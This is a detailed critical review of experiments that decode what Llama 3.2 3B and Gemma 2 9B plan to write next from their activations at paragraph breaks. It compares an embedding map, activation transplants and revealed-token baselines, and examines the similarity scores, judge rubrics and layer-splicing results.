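Here z is the vector of 73,728 normalized inputs, ê is the predicted embedding of 1,024 numbers, W is a matrix of weights, and b is a constant vector. Each number in ê is a weighted sum of all the inputs, plus a constant.

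Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between ê and the true embedding, averaged over the 1,024 dimensions. The researchers used 100,000 samples, about 1% of the paragraphs they had, and went through them ten times in batches of 1,024, for a total of roughly 980 updates. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, began at 0.00002 and fell by a fifth after every pass. Training also penalized large weights, but the penalty (10⁻⁷) was too small to have had much effect.

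To read a new paragraph break, they compute ê and give it to SONAR's decoder. The decoder doesn't receive the prompt, the earlier paragraphs or any of Llama's activations. But it has learned a great deal about language, and Duquenne and colleagues warn that a decoder may restore information from what it has learned rather than from the embedding. A plausible date or city in the decoded text is therefore weak evidence that Llama's activations contained one.

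### How much the map explains

W has 1,024 × 73,728 entries, or about 75 million weights. Each of the 1,024 outputs can be treated as a separate regression, so the fairer comparison is between 73,728 weights and 100,000 training paragraphs. That is still enough weights for ordinary least squares, solved exactly, to remove about 74% of the training error even if the inputs were random numbers. Only a test on other paragraphs could therefore show whether the map had learned anything.

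Pochinkov's earlier post gives such a test. It also describes a second, nonlinear map, a neural network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) with two hidden layers of 8,192 units. Both maps have 61,440 inputs, which corresponds to 20 sub-layers of Llama, but the post also says they used layers 16 to 27, which would be 24 sub-layers. The table gives the published losses, and its other two columns are calculations that do not appear in the post.

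| Map | Weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Variance explained in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63 million | 0.750 | 0.784 | about 22% |
| Two hidden layers | 579 million | 0.724 | 0.758 | about 24% |

The last column assumes that each dimension of the target has a variance of 1, which should be about right because the maps in the post predict normalized SONAR vectors. A map that always predicted the average embedding would then have a loss of 1. The linear map's loss of 0.784 is 21.6% lower, so it accounts for 21.6% of the variation between paragraphs.

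The linear map's training loss is only slightly lower than its validation loss, so it did not simply memorize its examples. The short training with small updates may have helped prevent this, and so may the amount of data. The post describes 100,000 whole answers with about a million paragraphs, 99% of them for training. If the map was trained on all of those, it had about 16 examples for every weight in each regression. The validation loss could still be slightly lower than it would be on entirely new answers if the data was split by paragraph rather than by answer, because the training set would then include neighbouring paragraphs on the same subject.

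No map from activations could explain 100% of the variance, because the embedding of a paragraph depends partly on choices that the model had not yet made at the break. A natural estimate of the upper limit would come from sampling the next paragraph again with the full original context. If the squared distance between the SONAR vectors of two such samples were half that between unrelated paragraphs, a perfect reading could explain about half of the variance, and the map's 22% would be over 40% of what could be explained. Neither the post nor the paper gives this distance. A map trained on the preceding text alone would also explain some of the variance, and that lower reference point matters just as much.

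The nonlinear map has about nine times as many weights and explains only two or three percentage points more. Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) left it out of their main results because it was not much better. The two maps also tended to succeed and fail on the same paragraphs, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between their scores.

The simplest interpretation is that most of what these maps can find is present in linear form, so a weighted sum can recover it. This is some evidence against the worry that the plan comes from a complex probe rather than the activation, since the extra complexity improved the results so little. But both maps had the same inputs, training data and targets, and any of these could have limited them equally. Neither could detect information spread over several tokens. A nonlinear map also usually needs more data than a linear one, and the paper's dataset has about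 a hundred times as many paragraphs as the final map used.

### The size of the weights

Pochinkov and colleagues also examined W to see which parts of Llama the map relied on. They divided the matrix into one block per sub-layer and computed each block's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The mean was 3.56 for attention blocks and 3.39 for feed-forward blocks, with spreads of 0.42 and 0.38. The earlier post gives the same two numbers for layer 16 alone and concludes that the map weights attention somewhat more heavily.

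This is weak evidence, because the difference of 0.17 is less than half of either spread. Neighbouring sub-layers also tend to contain overlapping information, so a linear map can weight either one, or both with opposite signs, and make nearly the same predictions.

There is also a more basic problem. Training starts from random weights, which have a norm of their own. With the default starting values in PyTorch and 73,728 inputs, each block would begin with a norm of about

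√(1,024 × 3,072 / (3 × 73,728)) ≈ 3.8

which is close to the reported figures. If the researchers used those defaults, much of what they measured may be left over from the random start, because the penalty on large weights was far too weak to remove it. A better test would retrain the map without the attention outputs, then without the feed-forward outputs, and compare the validation losses.

### Why the decoded text is vague and repetitive

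The decoded paragraphs often stay on the right subject but keep repeating a few phrases. Pochinkov attributes much of this repetition to training on squared error.

Suppose that at some break in a travel article the next paragraph is equally likely to be about food, with embedding a, or about hotels, with embedding b, and that the map cannot tell which. If it predicts m, its expected error is

½‖a − m‖² + ½‖b − m‖²

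If the next paragraph's embedding is equally likely to be a or b, predicting a gives an expected squared error of ½‖a − b‖², because the error is zero half the time and ‖a − b‖² the other half. Predicting the midpoint, (a + b)/2, gives only ¼‖a − b‖². This is the lowest possible expected error, even though the midpoint is the embedding of neither paragraph. With more than two possibilities, the best prediction is their average weighted by probability, which a linear map can only approximate.

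The map averages over all the paragraphs it cannot distinguish. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama may write mostly about food, but if the map cannot extract this from the activations, it will still average over food and hotels. A vague prediction therefore does not prove that Llama's next topic was uncertain.

Averaging keeps what the likely paragraphs have in common, such as a broad subject and a tone, and cancels much of what distinguishes them. It also shrinks the prediction toward the average embedding. For the best possible prediction under squared error, the share of variance explained equals the squared length of the predictions divided by that of the targets, with both measured from that average. At 22% of variance explained, predictions are typically about 0.47 times as long as the targets, and the cosine similarity between the two, measured from the same average, is also about 0.47.

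SONAR's decoder has had little training on such vectors. Duquenne and colleagues trained it on embeddings of real sentences and, in an extra stage, also on random points between the embeddings of a sentence and its translation, but those two have the same meaning, unlike food and hotels. Informal tests with random noise, reported in the discussion below *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders*, suggest that decoding begins to break down when the cosine similarity to the original embedding falls below about 0.9, though this varied a lot from text to text. That figure is not directly comparable with 0.47, because it includes whatever component all SONAR embeddings share. An average of plausible paragraphs is probably also easier to decode than a vector with random noise. Even so, the decoder is likely to be unreliable on many of the map's predictions, and it may well repeat itself when a vector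 contains a subject but few specifics.

Others have had similar problems predicting embeddings. The AI Safety Camp team's earlier predictors gave nearly the same output for every text. Meta trained one version of its Large Concept Model with squared error, and according to AIRI, a Russian research institute, that version showed low stability. *SONAR-LLM* (2025), from one of AIRI's labs, still predicts a SONAR vector but changes the loss. During training, the frozen SONAR decoder takes the predicted vector, and the loss depends on how much probability the decoder gives to each token of the true next sentence. The loss is therefore high for a midpoint between two sentences if the decoder can write neither of them well from it.

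Pochinkov suggests the same change for the embedding map. It would probably make the decoded paragraphs more fluent, but it could not add information that the activations lack. If the activations did not indicate whether the next paragraph was about food or hotels, the map might still produce a fluent paragraph about hotels, and a reader would find it harder to see that the topic was a guess.

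## How closely the recovered paragraphs match the real ones

A similarity score between a recovered paragraph and the real one is hard to interpret on its own, because unrelated paragraphs rarely score exactly zero and a model given the same context twice rarely writes the same paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) therefore produced several kinds of comparison text and scored them the same way as the output of the transplant and the embedding map.

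### What each comparison measures

The lowest baseline is text that Llama 3.2 3B writes from an empty prompt. Its mean cosine similarity to the real paragraph is 0.20, presumably because both are prose in the same model's style. The corresponding baseline in the 2024 experiment was 0.03, with a different embedding model and different texts, so the baseline varies between studies.

In the revealed-token baselines, Llama also starts from the empty prompt but receives the first one, five or ten tokens of the real paragraph. One token provides roughly the same information as a copy of the last layer. The five- and ten-token baselines measure how much of a paragraph Llama can guess from its opening, without the earlier text or the saved activations.

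For regeneration, Llama receives the full original context and writes the paragraph again. Only the random draws differ from the original run, so the mean similarity of 0.82 measures how much chance alone changes the paragraph. That score is a natural target for the transplant, which also produces one random sample.

The embedding map can score above the similarity between two independent samples, because it predicts an average. If all embeddings have length 1 and two independent samples from the same context have a mean similarity of s, the average of all possible samples has length √s. Its mean cosine with a single sample is also √s, or about 0.91 for s = 0.82. This calculation is not in the paper, and it assumes that the average could be turned into text without loss. A bland paragraph that contains only what the likely continuations share can therefore score higher than a specific one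 with the wrong details. This may account for some of the map's lead over the transplant.

In the last comparison, SONAR encodes the real paragraph and decodes it again, without any forecast. The result scores 0.94, so encoding and decoding lower the score by only about 0.06. Most of the map's errors must therefore come from its predictions or from the decoder's difficulty with vectors unlike those of real text.

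### The similarity scores

Pochinkov and colleagues used two embedding models, Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B and all-mpnet-base-v2. The second is the model from the 2024 experiment. They also used BLEURT, a neural network trained to imitate human ratings of how well one text matches another. The table gives mean scores, and a dash means the paper gives no number.

| Text compared with the real paragraph | Cosine, Qwen3 | Cosine, all-mpnet-base-v2 | BLEURT |
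|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | – | 0.19 |
| Transplant | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Five revealed tokens | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Embedding map | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Regeneration | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Real paragraph through SONAR | 0.94 | – | – |

Both methods do much better than the empty prompt and much worse than regeneration. Under Qwen3, the transplant gets 37% of the way from the empty prompt to regeneration, five revealed tokens get 48%, and the map gets 56%.

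The map's lead over the transplant grows from 0.12 to 0.18 with all-mpnet-base-v2, while its lead over five revealed tokens almost disappears with BLEURT, at 0.404 against 0.396. The transplant scores lower than five tokens on all three measures, but whether the map does better than five tokens depends on the measure. The nonlinear map again does no better than the linear one, with a similarity of 0.50 against 0.51 under all-mpnet-base-v2.

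Scores vary widely around these averages. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, both methods' scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, which is larger than the difference between their means. If the scores were roughly normal, a randomly chosen map output would score higher than a randomly chosen transplant about three times in four. The two methods also succeed on partly different paragraphs. The rank correlation between their scores is 0.43, compared with 0.82 between the linear and nonlinear maps. Combining both readings of a break might therefore reveal more than either one alone, although the paper does not test this.

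### Scores from a model judge

Pochinkov and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare each text with the real paragraph using a written rubric. They wanted to find out whether the recovered paragraph had the right subject, the right facts or only the right tone, which can't be determined from a cosine of 0.55. The model had to give brief reasons before each score, which earlier research had found to make such scores more reliable.

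The subject scale runs from 0 to 4, with −1 for texts that have no subject to compare. The rubric illustrates most levels with a pair of topics:

- 0: unrelated, such as corporate law and particle physics
- 1: a vaguely similar field, such as biology and physics
- 2: a related domain, such as history and archaeology
- 3: the same general topic, such as the ancient Mayans
- 4: the same exact focus, such as ancient Mayan architecture

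The detail scale runs from 0 to 3, and −1 again means there is nothing to compare. A score of 1 means the paragraphs share basic details without specifics, 2 means they also share some supporting facts, and 3 means they share precise, quantitative or technical details.

| Text compared with the real paragraph | Related subject or better | Basic shared details or better | Moderately deep details or better |
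|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 4% | – | – |
| Transplant | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| Embedding map | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Five revealed tokens | 55% | 55% | 17% |
| Ten revealed tokens | 51% | – | – |
| Regeneration | 99% | – | 79% |

The subject score for five tokens comes from Pochinkov's earlier post on the experiments. The post's other figures differ from the paper's by a few points at most. The map is clearly best at finding the subject and clearly worst at recovering details. The transplant does about as well on details as revealing five tokens, but worse on the subject.

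The 51% score for ten revealed tokens looks wrong. Ten tokens include the first five, so they should reveal the subject at least as often, yet five tokens score 55%. In the earlier post, at the looser threshold of a vaguely similar field, ten tokens scored 84% and five scored 62%. Tightening the threshold to a related domain lowered the scores for five tokens, the transplant and the map by 5 to 10 percentage points each, but it lowered the score for ten tokens by 33. A misprint or a scoring error seems more likely than a real effect. If the ten-token score had fallen about as much as the others, it would be between 74% and 79%, and the map would be level with it on subject instead of 25 points ahead. The comparison with five tokens does not have this problem.

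The lowest detail score also seems too easy to get. The judge credited 52% of transplants with at least basic shared details, but only 43% with a related subject. So at least 9% of transplants were judged to share details with a paragraph from a field that was at best vaguely similar. This can happen when both texts describe, say, the benefits of following expert advice, but such overlap is weak evidence that the activations contained any facts. The threshold of 2 separates the methods much better.

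Even regeneration reached that threshold only 79% of the time. Some of the shortfall must come from random sampling, since Llama may produce different facts when it writes the paragraph again. Headings probably account for some too, since a heading with no details gets −1 even if the method reproduced it perfectly. The transplant recovered moderately deep details about a fifth as often as regeneration, which has the full context, and the map about one twenty-fifth as often.

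According to the earlier post, Pochinkov adjusted the scoring procedure until it mostly matched personal intuition. This is a sensible way to develop a rubric, but a weak check on the finished scores. Ratings from several people who did not know which method produced each text would be better, though the map's repetitive style would often reveal which texts it produced. The judge's scores are also not independent. For the map, the rank correlation was 0.61 between entities and subject, and 0.45 between coherence and detail. Pochinkov suspects that the map's incoherent outputs lower all the scores. If so, a low detail score may sometimes reflect poorly written SONAR output more than missing information.

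### The subject or the details

The two methods differ as much in style as in content. In the earlier post, the judge rated 53% of transplants as mostly coherent or better, but only 2% of the map's paragraphs. The figure was 50% for ten revealed tokens and 81% for regeneration. When partially coherent paragraphs are also counted, the figures rise to 97% for transplants, 72% for the map and 98% for regeneration.

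Llama generates the transplanted paragraph one token at a time, and each token narrows down what can follow. After "Recent advancements in", it has to name a field, and it will write fluently about whichever one it names. If the saved activations lead it to the right field, it can go on to add fitting details, but nothing later will correct a wrong choice. Pochinkov attributes most of the transplant's failures to Llama losing the information it received, and suggests scaling up the copied activations to give them more influence.

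The map predicts something close to the average of the likely paragraphs rather than a single one of them, which fits the scores well. An average of ten plausible paragraphs about migraines is still about migraines, but it contains no particular trigger or treatment.

In one of the five randomly selected examples in the 2025 paper, the original paragraph calls understanding your migraine triggers the first step towards managing symptoms, and encourages readers to take control of their health. The map's version opens with "Understanding your migraine disorders is a key to managing and preventing migraine symptoms", then repeats that advice twice more, adding hardly anything new. It leaves out the triggers, which are the point of the original.

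The transplanted version is much better written but has the wrong subject. It begins with "Understanding the importance of sleep", recommends a consistent schedule and a suitable bedroom, and ends by urging the reader to take the first step towards better sleep. It shares the real paragraph's opening word, general field of health and encouraging closing tone. Sleep is a common topic in advice on migraines, so it may have come from earlier in the article, or Llama may have supplied it as a typical subject for such a paragraph.

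The second example is the poetry conference in Toronto, for which the transplant produced only a template with placeholders. The original paragraph calls it the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference and gives dates in May, more than 200 participants and a list of notable guests. The map produced the "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019", held in Cologne for the conference's 35th anniversary.

"Poetry" is correct, and so are two letters of an obscure abbreviation, "CD". SONAR is unlikely to have produced those letters from general language patterns alone, so they probably came from Llama's activations. The abbreviation may well have been in the title in Llama's prompt, in which case the map recovered something from the prompt. The 2019 date, Cologne and the anniversary are specific and plausible but wrong. A reader who saw only the map's output couldn't tell that "Poetry" was more reliable than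 "Cologne".

Such inventions can raise a paragraph's score under the rubric. On the entity scale, a score of 1 requires only entities of the same type, such as two cities, so Cologne in place of Toronto would qualify. In the earlier post, 57% of the map's paragraphs reached that level, compared with 30% of the transplants and 44% of the texts with five revealed tokens. The next level requires closer similarity, and 20% of the map's paragraphs and 6% of the transplants reached it.

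The transplant missed the specific subject in all five printed examples. Besides sleep and the conference template, it wrote about quantum computing instead of new crowdfunding rules and about nothingness instead of meritocracy. In the remaining example, it wrote only a heading, "Expected outcomes", instead of a contractor's quotation about a self-storage building. The map correctly identified migraines, poetry and the crowdfunding rules, and was at least close to the subject in the other two examples. Five examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they agree with the rubric's 76% and 43%.

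The map would be more useful for anticipating the general subject of what a model will write. The transplant sometimes recovers more, but the 15% of its outputs that match in detail look just like its fluent failures. Running it several times and comparing the results would help only partly, since two of the three astrophysics transplants from 2024 produced almost identical text on the wrong subject.

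### What "about five tokens" means

The abstract of the 2025 paper describes the decoded information as equivalent to "5+ tokens of future context", and the discussion compares it to a limited lookahead of 5 to 10 tokens. The equivalence is in similarity scores. When Llama sees only the first five tokens of a paragraph, the text it writes scores on average about as similar to the original as the text that the two methods recover. This does not show that the activations contain the next five tokens, or that they contain nothing about the sixth.

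How much five tokens reveal also varies a lot. In an example from the earlier post, a section is headed "Simple Recipe for an Organic One-Pot Pumpkin Soup". Its first five tokens, one of them a formatting mark, end at "Simple Recipe for an". They show that the section is a recipe but not that it is for soup, and two more words would have added that the dish is organic and cooked in one pot. In an encyclopedia entry, the first five tokens often name the subject. An average over such cases is convenient for comparison but doesn't measure how far ahead the model looks.

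The similarity gained per revealed token also varies. Similarity levels off at around 20 revealed tokens, so the same gain equals few tokens near the bottom of the curve and many near the top. On the flat part, a token count can't meaningfully describe a slightly better reading, so the scale could not be used for methods that come close to regeneration.

Embedding models also give extra weight to the beginning of a text, which complicates the comparison. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents and measured how much the embedding changed. Insertions at the beginning reduced the cosine similarity to the original by up to 12.3% more than insertions at the end. When they instead deleted half of a document's sentences, the median similarity was 10.6% lower if the sentences came from the beginning rather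 than the end. The pattern persisted when they shuffled the sentences, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because good writers often put the main point first.

Bias towards openings matters here because a text with five revealed tokens begins exactly like the original. The filter allows up to half of a paragraph to be revealed, so in short paragraphs much of the baseline's score may come from copied words. The map copies nothing, though it may still predict a similar opening, as with "Understanding your migraine". The bias therefore probably favours the baseline over the map, and "five tokens" may understate what the map recovers.

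The size of the effect for single paragraphs is less clear, since many such tests use much longer documents. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) tested how well embedding models found the passage that answers a question, using passages that averaged 117 words. The retrieval score for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large fell from 85 when the answer began within the first 100 characters to 71 when it began after the first 500. The score for NV-Embed-v2 fell only from 93 to 91. Passage length may explain some of these declines, since only longer passages can contain later answers.

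Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PosIR*, separated position from length, and their ten models included Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B. They divided documents into 20 positions and calculated an index from the best and worst retrieval scores:

PSI = 1 − (lowest score / highest score)

For Qwen3 Embedding 0.6B, the index was 0.21 in documents of up to 512 tokens and 0.49 in documents of 1,536 to 2,048 tokens. A typical paragraph is much shorter than 512 tokens, so the bias in the Qwen3 scores is probably modest. This result may not apply to all-mpnet-base-v2, because such biases seem to depend heavily on training data. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026), a Qwen3 model of the same size had almost no bias among most positions before training for retrieval, and afterwards was biased towards whichever part of the document the training examples had emphasized.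 A direct check would be to remove the first five or ten tokens from every text, including the original, and recompute the similarities.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that it favours the map. The map was trained on 100,000 examples of Llama's answers to a particular kind of request, so it could learn that these texts are usually educational, have many headings and end with paragraphs that encourage the reader. The revealed-token baseline had no such training. When Llama receives only "Understanding" and a few more words after an empty prompt, the input doesn't establish whether the text is a health article, a product description or a piece of fiction. Some of the map's score may therefore come from patterns it learned from the corpus rather than from information in the activation.

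Two baselines that need little compute would help to measure this. The first would decode the average SONAR embedding of the training paragraphs and score that one text against every original, which would show how high a score knowledge of the corpus alone can produce. The second would train another linear map with the same data and target, but with an embedding of the first five tokens as its input. If that map scored above 0.55, the current map would be recovering less about the paragraph than a similarly trained map can from five tokens. A third baseline, trained on the text before the break, would test whether recovering this information requires Llama's activations.

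The transplant has no trained component, so it gets no such advantage, and its deficit relative to five tokens is easier to interpret. Under these conditions, one token's activations help Llama continue in an empty context slightly less than five actual words or word pieces do, which is still substantial help from a single position in the text.

### Why the transplant scored higher in 2024

Under all-mpnet-base-v2, the transplant's mean distance of 0.214 in 2024 corresponds to a similarity of about 0.79. In 2025, the same procedure and embedding model gave a similarity of 0.33. Such a large drop cannot come from the measure, so it must come from the language model, the paragraphs or both.

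The revealed-token baselines give the best clue because they use no saved activations. In Pochinkov and colleagues (2024), Gemma 2 9B, the counterpart to Llama, reached a similarity of about 0.70 from two revealed tokens. In the 2025 experiment, Llama reached only 0.44 from five. The 2025 paragraphs were evidently much harder to reconstruct from their openings.

One would expect this result from the prompts. In 2024, the second paragraph usually introduced a familiar subject by name, so a model that gets the name right and writes a general introduction will come very close to the original. There were also only 20 topic pairs, so a few easy ones could raise the average considerably. The 2025 paragraphs came from a million answers to varied requests, and most occurred inside an article. They include headings, quotations and conclusions, and they often open with phrases such as "In the meantime"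 that fit almost any subject. To match one, a method has to recover a particular point within the article's subject. This is more like the harder topics from 2024, where transplants kept "alternative energy" but lost "storage".

The choice of model may also matter. Gemma 2 9B has about three times as many parameters as Llama 3.2 3B, and it may form a richer representation at the break or make better use of a single transplanted token. Pochinkov found the smaller model weaker in a related task, where it usually struggled to write about a subject without naming it. The tokens also differ, since Llama's paragraph-break token usually includes the preceding full stop.

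A smaller experiment in the 2025 paper helps to separate these explanations. Pochinkov and colleagues went back to Gemma 2 9B and 20 pairs of assigned topics, keeping the general design from 2024. According to the earlier post, the prompts told Gemma not to name either topic. Transplants from the double newline had a mean similarity of 0.48 to the second paragraph, much closer to Llama's 0.33 than to the 0.79 from 2024. The procedures were not identical, as the newer experiment drew 64 continuations per position, so the difference of about 0.3 between the two Gemma results is only a rough estimate of how much naming the topic adds. It still suggests that the prompts account for more of the decline than the model does.

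The 2025 scores are the better guide for ordinary prose. The 2024 result shows how well a transplant can work when the next paragraph has a familiar subject and begins by naming it. To find out how much a larger model would improve the result on varied text, researchers would need to run Gemma 2 9B on the 2025 prompts, with its own regenerations as the reference.

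## Which layers and tokens carry the information, and how far ahead it reaches

The transplant and the embedding map both use many layers at once, always from the paragraph break, so their scores don't show which layers matter or whether the token before the break would have worked as well. Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) examined both questions by varying the transplant in Gemma 2 9B. They then trained a new embedding map on Llama 3.2 3B to look for a plan of the whole answer.

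### Splicing two runs together

For the layer experiment, they asked the model for 50 words on cleaning a house, followed by 50 words on a second topic. In run A the second topic was polycystic kidney disease, and in run B it was monster trucks. They saved the activations at the break from both runs and spliced them at a layer K:

h_ℓ = h_ℓ(A) for ℓ ≤ K

h_ℓ = h_ℓ(B) for ℓ > K

They transplanted this hybrid into an empty context, let the model write, and compared the results with the original paragraphs on kidneys and on trucks. They repeated this for every K, and with the two runs swapped. When K is 0 the whole state comes from run B, and when K is 42 it all comes from run A, so the topic has to change at some K in between. A layer matters if moving the splice past it changes the topic.

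| Layers of Gemma 2 9B | Change in cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 to 25 | below 0.05 |
| 25 to 35 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| Last layer | about 0.1 |

The paper does not define these changes precisely. They are probably totals for each group of layers. They can't all be amounts per layer, because ten layers at 0.15 each would add up to 1.5, far more than the likely difference between a text about trucks and one about kidneys.

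The last row shows the effect of the first-token leak alone. Replacing the last layer has a clear effect, but a smaller one than replacing layers 25 to 35, whose contents reach later tokens only as keys and values. So, at least for this pair of topics, the transplant carries information about more than the first word.

The experiment shows where later tokens get the topic, which may not be where the model computes it. Layer 30 of the break can change the subject only if its vector contains the topic and the attention heads of later tokens copy it from there. The small effect below layer 25 could mean that the topic has not yet moved from the prompt to the break, or that later tokens don't copy it at that depth. Above layer 35 the topic is probably still present, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but a token that gets it so late has few layers left to turn it into a word.

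The scoring method hides some of the effect too. To measure what information was available, and not how reliably it came through, Pochinkov and colleagues generated 64 continuations per hybrid and scored the best match to each original. (Elsewhere the paper gives the number as 100.) Suppose only 5% of a hybrid's continuations are about monster trucks. The chance that at least one of the 64 is about them is

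1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96

so this hybrid would score almost as high on trucks as one that wrote about nothing else. The lower layers could make a topic much more likely without changing the best match. An average over all 64 continuations would show this, and it would be a useful second curve.

A larger weakness is that the whole result depends on one pair of topics. Kidney disease and monster trucks differ in vocabulary, tone and audience, and the layers that separate them may not be the ones that separate migraine triggers from migraine treatments. Still, the general region is plausible (layers 25 to 35 in Gemma, or 60% to 83% of the way up). The embedding map worked about as well without the first half of Llama's layers. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026), a study of programming tasks, searched the 64-layer Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B for attention heads that convey which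 operation the model is about to write. The 122 heads it selected were all between layers 28 and 55, or 44% to 86% of the way up.

The result need not conflict with the finding by Pochinkov and colleagues (2024) that attention outputs in Gemma's first 18 layers already distinguish the two paragraphs. They used tokens from throughout both paragraphs, and most of those tokens could attend to earlier words on their own topic. At the break, the second paragraph has no words yet, so the model has to get the topic from the prompt or infer it. That may well take more layers than detecting that the last few words were about astrophysics.

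### Transplants from the tokens around the break

The second variation keeps all the layers and changes the token. Pochinkov and colleagues (2025) had Gemma write texts on 20 pairs of topics and transplanted the activations of each token within ten positions of the break, one token at a time. They generated 64 continuations per position and compared them with the original first and second paragraphs. They give separate figures for one text, which moves from blockchain to ancient Mayan architecture:

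| Position of the transplanted token | Similarity to the blockchain paragraph | Similarity to the architecture paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 0.45–0.55 | 0.05–0.15 |
| At the break | 0.20–0.30 | 0.50–0.60 |
| After the break | 0.10–0.20 | 0.70–0.80 |

Over all 20 pairs, the mean similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break (spread 0.08), 0.48 at the break (spread 0.15) and 0.65 after it (spread 0.12). The 0.12 before the break may reflect little more than the style that two explanatory paragraphs share. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that Gemma is relatively myopic and forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches the double newline.

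The further rise to 0.65 may reflect text already written rather than a better forecast. A token inside the second paragraph can attend to the words before it, so its activations contain information about those words as well as any information about what comes next. The break is the last position at which none of the second paragraph exists. These results are discouraging for an overseer who wants to know the next topic in advance, since the warning comes one token before the paragraph begins.

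Activations before the break may contain information about the next paragraph even though similarity there is low, because the second run continues the text from the point where the activations were copied. Suppose the model is halfway through a sentence about blockchain, and its activations at that token also contain the information that Mayan architecture follows. The copied last layer predicts the next word of the sentence, and the copied keys and values carry information about blockchain, so the second run will write about blockchain. The information about architecture might never affect the output unless the second run finished its paragraph, started another and then retrieved the topic from the one transplanted token.

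This objection is weakest at the final full stop of the first paragraph. The model is about to end the paragraph there, so the copied last layer should give a double newline a high probability. The transplanted run would then often produce a break straight away and start a new subject. If the full stop had contained the second topic in an accessible form, at least some of the 64 continuations should have been about it. Gemma tokenizes the full stop and the double newline separately, and Pochinkov and colleagues report that the later topic becomes significant only at the newline. They don't give a separate average for the full stop, which would be the most informative number in the experiment.

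A small change to the procedure would avoid the problem for earlier tokens. After transplanting a token from the middle of the first paragraph, the researchers could add a double newline by hand and let the model write from there. The model would have to start a new paragraph, and only the transplanted token could tell it the subject. Alternatively, the researchers could train an embedding map at each position to predict the second paragraph, since a trained map can extract information that has no effect on the next few words.

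### Breaks in the wrong place

Pochinkov and colleagues replaced a token near the paragraph break in the original text with a double newline, ran the model on the altered text, and transplanted the activations of this false break. Like a real break, the false break could attend to the prompt and to all the text before it.

| Position | Ordinary token transplanted | Double newline transplanted |
|---|---|---|
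| Before the true break | 0.12 | 0.45 (five tokens early) |
| At the true break | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| After the true break | 0.65 | 0.31 (five tokens late) |

All these figures are similarities to the original second paragraph. In the middle column, the figures for positions before and after the break are the averages given above. Placing a double newline five tokens early, probably in the middle of a sentence, raises the similarity from about 0.12 to 0.45. The model therefore did not need to finish its first paragraph before turning to the second topic. That topic was available all along, at least in the prompt, and the double newline was enough to bring it into the activations.

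The same replacement has the opposite effect when it is made five tokens late. By then the second paragraph has begun, and an ordinary token there conveys the paragraph's subject well. A double newline suggests instead that the paragraph is already over, or that its first few words were a heading. The prompt asked for only two topics, so there is no third topic for the model to move on to. The drop to 0.31 is therefore not surprising, and it shows that the text before a double newline affects what the model retrieves there.

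The two values in the middle row should be nearly equal. Replacing the true break with a double newline leaves the text unchanged, so both experiments transplant the same activations if they use the same texts. Yet one gives 0.48 and the other 0.62. If the published spreads (0.15 and 0.14) describe variation across 20 independent texts, the standard error of the difference is

√((0.15² + 0.14²) / 20) ≈ 0.046

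and the gap of 0.14 is about three times that. The procedures must have differed in some way that the paper does not mention, perhaps in the texts or in how the researchers combined the 64 continuations. A difference of 0.14 between the two columns therefore means little, whereas the differences of more than 0.3 in the other two rows are probably real.

The effect also varied widely from token to token, with a spread of 0.18. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that a double newline can cause the model to form a plan in certain cases, but not generally. This fairly summarizes the variation, although a rise from 0.12 to 0.45 is more than an occasional effect.

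### Fetching the topic or holding it

The results with inserted breaks suggest that the model can retrieve the second topic from the prompt when it reaches a double newline, so it doesn't need to hold the topic while writing the first paragraph. This retrieval would explain the jump at the break.

Sen Sharma and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence for this account, though from code. Their prompts listed two to four operations, such as checking a list for palindromes, for Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B to program in order. At several tokens before each operation began, the researchers summed the outputs of the 122 selected heads and inserted the result into a separate run of the same model, prompted to describe the operation. This avoids the weakness of the transplant because the second run answers a question instead of continuing the current line.

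The description matched the next operation about 60% of the time at the end of the preceding line, and over 90% of the time at the indentation that follows, three tokens before the operation. The model that judged the matches also accepted partial ones. The upcoming step was therefore often readable slightly before the most obvious boundary, and became much clearer within a token or so. The same procedure hardly worked with the full residual stream, even though that stream includes the outputs of these heads. Reading the whole state may therefore miss a plan that a more selective reading would find, which is another reason to be cautious about the low transplant scores before the break.

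Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly reads the task description, compares it with the code written so far, and does whatever remains. They tested this by changing what the selected heads read from the task description while the model was partway through an operation. The model switched to a different operation, which is hard to explain if it was following a plan stored elsewhere.

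Their argument rests partly on the structure of transformers. An attention head in layer 30 reads what layer 29 left at earlier tokens, so information moves up at least one layer each time it passes from one token to another. In a model with 42 layers, a plan formed at layer 30 could pass from token to token at most 12 times. The plan therefore can't be updated and passed along at every token for a whole paragraph, but it could stay at the break, because a token 100 positions later can still attend to the break directly. The successful transplants depend on such direct reading. A model could therefore retrieve the topic once, at the break, and afterwards attend to the break as well as the prompt.

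Other separators seem to work similarly. In one test from *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a vision-language model lists the panels of a picture that contain a requested shape, separated by commas. Linear probes on the last comma identified the panel just written with 94% accuracy at layer 12. By layer 17, probes could tell with 96% accuracy whether a given panel contained the shape, and by layer 18 they identified the next panel with 98% accuracy. We would expect this order if the model first finds its place in the list and then selects the next item. The pattern also resembles the comparison of task and progress that Sen Sharma and colleagues describe, although probes show only when information becomes readable, not which computation produced it.

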